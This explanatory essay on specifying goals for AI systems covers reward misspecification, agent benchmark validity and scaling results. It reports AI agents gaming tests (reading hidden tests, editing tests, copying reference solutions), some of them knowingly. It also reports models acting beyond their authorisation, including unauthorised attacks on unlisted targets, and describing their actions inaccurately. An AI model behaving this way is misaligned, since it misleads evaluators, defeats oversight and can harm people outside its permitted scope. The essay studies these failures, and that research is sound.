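Changing a weight makes one item in the reward matter more or less, but it can't add an item the designers left out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found several such omissions when they trained policies similar to Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and scored only about 30 on CARLA's test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

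The weights changed how the cars behaved. Pairs in which both cars had a very low collision penalty made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. But raising the penalty for leaving the road above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference.

The reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. The researchers had already set the penalty to its maximum for the test, and a larger one would only have made the detour more attractive, so they needed to change what the reward counted as a violation. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which CARLA counted as a violation but the researchers' reward did not.

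Giving way to other traffic is harder to put into a reward. Sisask and colleagues had not found a general rule for deciding whether a car had given way at a line, so they left giving way out of the reward. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When they hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the cars had learned to avoid each other but not which of them had priority.

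Self-play makes this kind of failure more likely. A chess program and its opponent need to share only the rules, but drivers also depend on shared conventions, and cars that practise only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that no human follows. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Recordings of human driving can supply some of what the weights leave out. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps reduced the share of tests in which the car caused a collision from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%, while self-play on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.2%. The recordings were meant to show the cars how people drive, but on a small number of maps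 they also made the cars better at avoiding crashes.

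## What does a capability score mean when an AI agent can pass the test without doing the task?

A simulated car can exploit a gap in the formula that scores it, but it can't access the formula itself. An *AI agent*, here a language model that can run commands and edit files, works on a computer that may also hold the tests, traces of the answers or the program that grades it. Coding and research tests for agents usually include a written task, a workspace of files and tools, and an automatic grader that checks the result.

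OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding tests, works. Each problem comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature that the programmers of an open-source project have already dealt with. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass every test in both sets.

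The written task describes what the agent should do, but the grader determines what counts as having done it, so the grader in practice specifies the goal. The intended goal is working software, and a score measures the ability to write it only if passing the tests coincides with doing the task.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define the *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the agent completes half the time. They used 170 tasks, ranging from one-second choices to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting most of them, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. They then fitted this formula to each agent's results:

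p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The symbols mean:

- p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task.
- t is the time that people who succeeded took, on average.
- h is the agent's time horizon.
- β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ turns any number x into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−x).

When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86. A model with o3's horizon would then have an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

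The calculation counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two results, but some give a score, and for these the researchers had to choose a pass mark that represented human performance. On the research engineering tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The horizon depends on fitting p, the probability of success, so it can't be calculated without deciding what counts as success.

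The horizon also depends on which tasks are used and whose time is measured. When METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Equal ratios of time don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

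### Three horizons for one model

These choices matter less than the one METR faced in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as expected. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task the model uncovered information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

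| What METR does with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts attempts where the model cheated as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, would put Sol far ahead of both.

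A simplified example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. Without cheating, it succeeds three times and fails three times. It passes the other four times by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researchers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Using this task alone, with β at 0.86, Kwa and colleagues' formula gives time horizons of about 3, 8 and 21 hours.

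Discarding the doubtful attempts assumes that they would otherwise have gone much like the rest. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well, and the estimated horizon is too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit for Sol is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

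METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Correct work that fails the test

Cheating makes an agent look better at the intended task than it is, but a faulty grader can also hide ability by failing an agent that did what the task asked. OpenAI tried to prevent such grading errors in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests.

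It audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so many working solutions failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one of these cases, the original programmers had fixed three issues together, and the tests covered all three, but the agent's instructions described only one.

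The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that scored 80.9% might therefore have had little left to gain by programming better.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of that setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, including its own, and got each to reproduce details of some original solutions or problem texts. A model that has memorized the solution can therefore pass a faulty test that a good programmer new to the project might fail.

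OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed those tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

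The faults again included tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements, but some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If tests that check too little were the main fault in no more than 9.4% of tasks, they would explain at most about 69 of these. In the others, the model probably met requirements that nobody had stated properly, either by guessing them from the surrounding code or by having seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives some support for the second explanation.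 It reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### When is the intended ability necessary?

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a condition for trusting a high score. A benchmark has *protocol validity* if its whole procedure makes the intended capability necessary for success, including what the agent can read and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader works. OpenAI's audits mostly exposed the converse problem, in which the capability is necessary but not sufficient. A programmer with all the intended skill could still fail. To measure capability well, a test has to make the capability both necessary and sufficient for success.

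Shao and colleagues look for three things before they conclude that a score is misleading. The procedure made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use what it finds, they don't count the run. They do count a run in which the agent looked for no shortcut at all but the grader credited invalid work. They measure the effect on the score by

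G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

They audited records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a confirmed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious runs only) | 106 | 21.7% |
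| SWE-bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 10.8% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

Four other sets of runs, all from Tencent's internal tests, also had no confirmed problems. In Frontier Science, which is meant to test scientific reasoning, the agents mostly found the paper a question came from and copied its solution. The 67.0% covers only runs that passed. Confirmed cases make up about a third of all 960 attempts.

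The percentages for the SWE-bench tests and two others don't show how common the problem is on those benchmarks, because the researchers preselected runs that looked suspicious. The judge was a language model, usually GPT-5.5, which had produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science runs. People who labelled 53 of those runs by hand found copying in 38. The judge flagged 29 of those 38 and wrongly flagged 2 others, so the real share may be higher than 67.0%.

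Shao and colleagues could calculate G only where they had a score without the shortcut to compare with, which left five cases:

| What made the shortcut possible | G, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| The grader had a loophole | 0.859 |
| Repeated feedback revealed what the grader wanted | 0.835 |
| The order of the data gave away much of the answer | 0.621 |
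| The agent could find the paper behind the question | 0.447 |

These are individual cases that somebody had already found, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is. The empty submission got its mark without any ability. The agents answering the science questions did use a skill, because scientists also need to find out whether somebody has already solved a problem. Their score is misleading only if people take it as evidence that the agents can derive the answers themselves.

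### Tests that contradict the task

An auditor who reads the records of a run has to infer whether the agent did the task honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this inference by setting tests that no honest agent can pass. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. If the right answer to a calculation is 2, for example, the altered test may require 3. In a second version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told agents to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if they found that the tests were wrong. Every pass therefore breaks the instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

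GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered answer, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, while others also wrote code that recognised a test and handled it as a special case.

On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. The rate was still above 85% when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests, so the model can't be excused just because the loosest version told it to pass all the tests as well as follow the written task. The strictest version told the model to stop if the tests were wrong and not to tailor its code to them, but OpenAI's o3 still passed 33%.

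The same changes of wording, a few sentences long, changed what the models pursued but left their scores on the original, solvable programming problems about the same, with no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that people can sometimes adjust a model's goal separately from its skill.

Other changes affected both cheating and honest performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original problems. Allowing several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Agents use tests and feedback to find their mistakes, but can also use them to work out what they would have to fake. Letting agents end a task by asking for human help worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench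 problems with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, with a relatively small drop in performance on the original problems. Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less.

A cheating rate is itself a benchmark score, so it depends on the opportunities to cheat that the designers included. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of task, including mathematical research, office work and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next lowest model and 78% for Grok. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities, not that it never cheats.

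### Is finding a shortcut an ability?

Getting past a grader can take considerable skill. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that worked out how a test generated its random numbers and then made the best choice in every round. A company that pays people to find weaknesses in its software would value that skill. For anyone who wants to know what a model could do against its developers' wishes, a cheating attempt that METR marks as a failure may be more worrying than an honest success. Arguably, then, 11.3 hours understates what Sol can do.

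This is a good reason to measure the skill, but the 270-hour figure doesn't measure it. In Kwa and colleagues' formula, t is the time people took to do the task by the rules. If a model is allowed to take a shortcut, a fair comparison would time people who are allowed to take it too, and they might need ten minutes for a task that takes two days to do properly. Counting the shortcut as a success treats it as two days' work, although nobody has timed how long the shortcut takes a person.

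A better reason to think 11.3 hours is too low is that a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR's usual method counts the attempt as a failure either way. If people could quickly tune the model to do the task honestly, it would still count as capable under Shah and colleagues' definition. METR thinks its prompts and the wording of its tasks may affect how often models cheat, and the results from *ImpossibleBench* support this. Running the tasks again with stricter instructions might reveal some of this hidden ability.

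A model may also cheat even when it understands the task. METR (2025) examined the written reasoning of earlier models and concluded that they were aware that their cheating was not what people wanted. If so, explaining the intended goal more clearly would not have been enough, and the developers would have had to change which goal the models pursued.

Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by reporting honest success and cheating as separate rates. In the invented example of ten attempts, they would report 30% honest success and 40% cheating. A software company could then use the first rate, and a security team could use both. But anyone ranking models by a single number still has to decide how much a cheating attempt counts.

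### Work that a program can't grade

Even if no agent could fool the grader, the score would cover only tasks that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. He argues that the time horizon therefore reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work inside AI companies. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

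Kwa and colleagues had looked for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This partly answers Witkin, because it suggests that the trend doesn't depend entirely on tidy tasks. However, a program could grade even the messiest of these tasks.

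METR has since tried tasks that need human judgement, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its results from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When people judge the work, an agent has no grading program to exploit, but it could still pass by producing something that looks more useful than it is.

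## Do more capable systems make goals easier or harder to specify?

A more capable agent may be better at producing work that only looks useful, but it may also need less explanation of what would be useful. Some people argue that stronger optimisers find more ways to score well on a proxy without achieving the intended goal. A clumsy player of CoastRunners could not have timed its laps to hit the targets as they reappeared, so the game's faulty score would have done less harm. Others argue that stronger learners need fewer words and examples to understand a goal. Someone who asks a capable language model to win a boat race doesn't have to explain that racers try to finish.

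Both arguments could be right, because the first is about what a system does with a badly specified goal and the second is about how much people have to specify.

### Stronger agents with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the first argument in four simulations. Their agents controlled cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. Each simulation had a true reward and at least one faulty proxy, with nine proxies in all. The researchers trained agents on a proxy and graded them on the true reward. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tests they also changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information.

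| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
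| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, cars join a highway from a side road. The agent controls the joining cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the side road and left them there.

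The proxy, average speed, can improve even when one commuter never gets to work. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all eleven then drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the other ten drive at 25, the average is 250/11, or about 22.7.

A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen the proxy work and had little warning of the change. Pan and colleagues tried three ways of detecting such changes by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and each did badly on at least one task.

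The traffic case is extreme because it was the only one the researchers tested in which the proxy and the true reward tended to move in opposite directions. True reward also fell in cases where the two usually rose together, so a good correlation in ordinary behaviour doesn't make a proxy safe. But the number of failures depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counts as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, 4,200 extra units cost about as much as one visit. A patient who cared mainly about health would prefer the larger network.

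### How far can a proxy be pushed?

Pan and colleagues studied proxies written by hand, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied proxies learned from judgements. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label which of two answers was better. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

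They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores are used to train the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

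The symbols mean:

- R is the gold score, set to 0 for the starting model.
- d is the distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that Philion and colleagues used to compare driving plans.
- α reflects how much the gold score gains at first as the model moves away from its starting point.
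- β reflects how quickly further optimisation eats into that gain.

Each method has its own α and β. Suppose that for best-of-n, α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and falls back to 0 when d is 5. Halving β would double both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

As the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), β fell smoothly, so people could optimise further before the gold score began to drop. More data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

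A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and their gaps between proxy and gold scores were similar. This seems to conflict with the traffic result, where larger networks did more harm. One possible reason is that both language models had already learned to imitate good human answers, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks found strategies that the smaller ones did not.

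Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of the model that pursues the goal, and they warn that their curves may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which represents the goal. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what human judges choose and what they want. Within those limits, a more capable reward model helped, and making the model that pursues the goal more capable did no extra damage.

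Some developers train directly on people's choices instead of using a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, which is some evidence that larger ones learn more of what the judges meant.

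Learning a goal from comparisons also gets expensive. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once K is larger than log M, only more comparisons can raise the ceiling. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises it by just 41%. The researchers proved this for a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is independent of the others. The formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a large reward model again took the place of people.

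### Did human feedback make GPT-3 more capable?

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, learned to predict the next word on web pages, but its users wanted it to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 people to write good answers to sample prompts and to rank the model's own answers. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the good answers, then to score well on a reward model learned from the rankings, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

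One can read InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 as a gain in goal specification. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, which would be a sensible continuation of a web page of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could do many of the tasks if people worded the prompt carefully. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with a GPT-3 of the same size, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. By Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts what people can quickly tune a model to do, GPT-3 already had much of the ability.

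Yet InstructGPT was also more competent at some tasks. On tasks that required the model to use only the text it was given, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It got worse at other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The same training therefore changed both what the model tried to do and how well it did it. The size of each change depends on whether one counts the abilities that GPT-3 showed only with careful prompting.

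The comparison between the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 shows that better specification mattered more to these users than a hundredfold increase in size, but it doesn't show that larger models are easier to instruct. The second argument has better support from the largest InstructGPT, which could often follow instructions about code and instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its extra training. It had learned something general about following instructions from a limited set of examples. This also made it easier to direct towards bad goals. When told to write something toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

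InstructGPT's mistakes also show how a capable learner can pick up more than people meant to teach. Ouyang and colleagues told the judges to reward the model for modesty about what it knew, and they suspect this taught it to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

### Which carries over better, skill or the intended goal?

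Researchers disagree about what happens when a system faces situations that its training did not cover. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that skills will carry over much better than the intended goal. In his view, mistaken beliefs get corrected whatever the goal, because they lead to failures, such as a bridge falling down. A mistaken goal gets no similar correction, because a system may pursue it with complete success. Soares also compares training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. The skills humans evolved on the savannah later helped them land on the moon, but people also invented contraception, which works against what evolution selected for.

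Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024. He thinks that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, and that language models learn human values early because their training text is full of them. He also points out that reward models can be small and simple compared with the systems they train.

When the coin was moved in CoinRun, the agent kept its skill but not the intended goal, which seems to support Soares. However, the training levels had varied the obstacles and never the coin's position, and a little variety in its position greatly reduced the problem. Skill doesn't always carry over either, as Shah and colleagues' upside-down test showed. In these experiments, whether a skill or goal carried over depended largely on whether training had varied the relevant conditions. Soares could reply that developers of very capable systems won't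 know in advance which situations to include in training.

The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect. Early humans had no concept of genes, so they could not have aimed to spread them, whereas a language model is trained on a lot of text about what people want. But people now understand what evolution selected them for, and most still don't adopt it as their goal. Millidge's point about text therefore supports the claim that a model understands what people want, but not that it has the same goals.

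His claim about judging has fairly good evidence for ordinary cases. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of people whose judgements they had not trained on 69.6% of the time, while the human judges agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Gao and colleagues' curves show the argument's weakness. Even if a reward model is accurate on typical answers, optimisation searches for the unusual answers that the model overrates, so the model has to be right about those too.

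Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules, are evidence for Soares's view because they can remove the intended restrictions while leaving the skills intact.

Recent attempts to make goals carry over have had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing how the model should behave, before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that similar training changed a model's behaviour only in tests close to the training material. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described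 well-behaved or badly behaved AI. These results do not show that skills generally carry over better than intended goals, or the reverse. *Selective Generalization* adds that training for new abilities can weaken existing good behaviour, and that just mixing in examples of good behaviour wasn't enough to prevent this.

### Cheating across model generations

If capability alone determined how much models exploit faulty tests, each generation should do it more than the last. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Their language-model judges counted a violation only if the run's record showed how the agent had got around the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this was relevant to its grade. Many agents had found the reference solution in the project's version history. The table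 gives the percentage of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits the first argument, and Sol's high figure is consistent with the cheating that left METR with three very different time horizons for the same model. The fall doesn't fit it, because the latest models are at least as capable. The number of tasks ranges from only 36 to 104, and the researchers did not give every model the same access to the internet or to past changes. The latest models may also have left less evidence of intent. Still, a fall from 68% to zero suggests that developers can greatly reduce one kind of cheating without making a model weaker overall.

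Fable 5 passed 13 more tasks than Fable 5.1, but it had violations on 12 of those 13, so part of its apparent advantage was cheating.

Other comparisons also show no steady link between capability and reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the kind of training mattered a great deal. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on tasks designed to study cheating, a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, cheated at a rate of 41% on a separate programming test, up from 4%. Larger models and those specialised in coding were more susceptible.

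*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models did better at what users wanted. The researchers gave agents a full description of a program and visible tests of its separate features, then used hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as reward hacking, though some of it may be lack of skill, since a weak programmer can try honestly and still fail to make the parts work together. Other cases are plainly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

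The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. So a stronger model may do better on a given task, but people will also give it longer tasks, where the gap tends to be wider. Models may also be more likely to cheat on problems at the edge of their ability. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) focused on problems that models solve only some of the time, and found that nearly every leading model tried to game the tests, even though the researchers had tightened security.

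### Knowing the limits and staying within them

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In its tests, the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so and described its actions inaccurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

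The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between the two. Users want an agent to work around a failed test or a missing file, for example, but not a locked account. An agent that asks about every obstacle is of little use, but one that never asks will eventually do something its user would have forbidden.

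More capable systems may need less explanation of what to achieve, but they have more ways to achieve it, and some of those ways need to be ruled out. Nobody had to tell GPT-3 not to break into other people's computers to finish a task, because it could not do so.

Writing down the limits may not be enough either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cyber operations before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it attacked unlisted targets, even though its instructions said that anything not on its target list was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then went ahead, for example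 because it judged the action harmless.

In those runs the model had understood the limit, so explaining it better would probably not have stopped the model. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards. The model may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, though that suspicion would not make the instructions less clear.

GPT-6 Astra is also the model with no confirmed violations in Luo and colleagues' audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but in the simulated attacks it broke the rules more than four times as often as Sol.

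## Can AI research be divided into work on capabilities and work on goals?

If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to attack only the targets on its list, the model would be safer and also more useful to a company that pays for security tests. The engineers could call this work safety research or product development. Many people deciding what to study, whom to hire or what to fund still want to know which of the two a project is. They usually contrast capabilities research with *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. "Safety research" is a broader term that also covers, for example, keeping knowledge of weapons out of a model.

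### Should research on goals catch up?

In 2017, Amodei counted complex goals as one part of intelligence. He thought research on them already had practical value because it would let people apply learning systems to more problems. According to Kaufman's summary, he saw a danger that if prediction and action got too far ahead, people might build a very general system while still beginners at specifying complex goals. He wanted research on goals to keep up with the rest of the field, and each project to be worthwhile as ordinary machine learning so that researchers could test their ideas against results.

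Kaufman asked why companies wouldn't do safety research anyway, since they also want systems that do as they are told. Amodei replied that this research has some benefit in the short run but more in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it.

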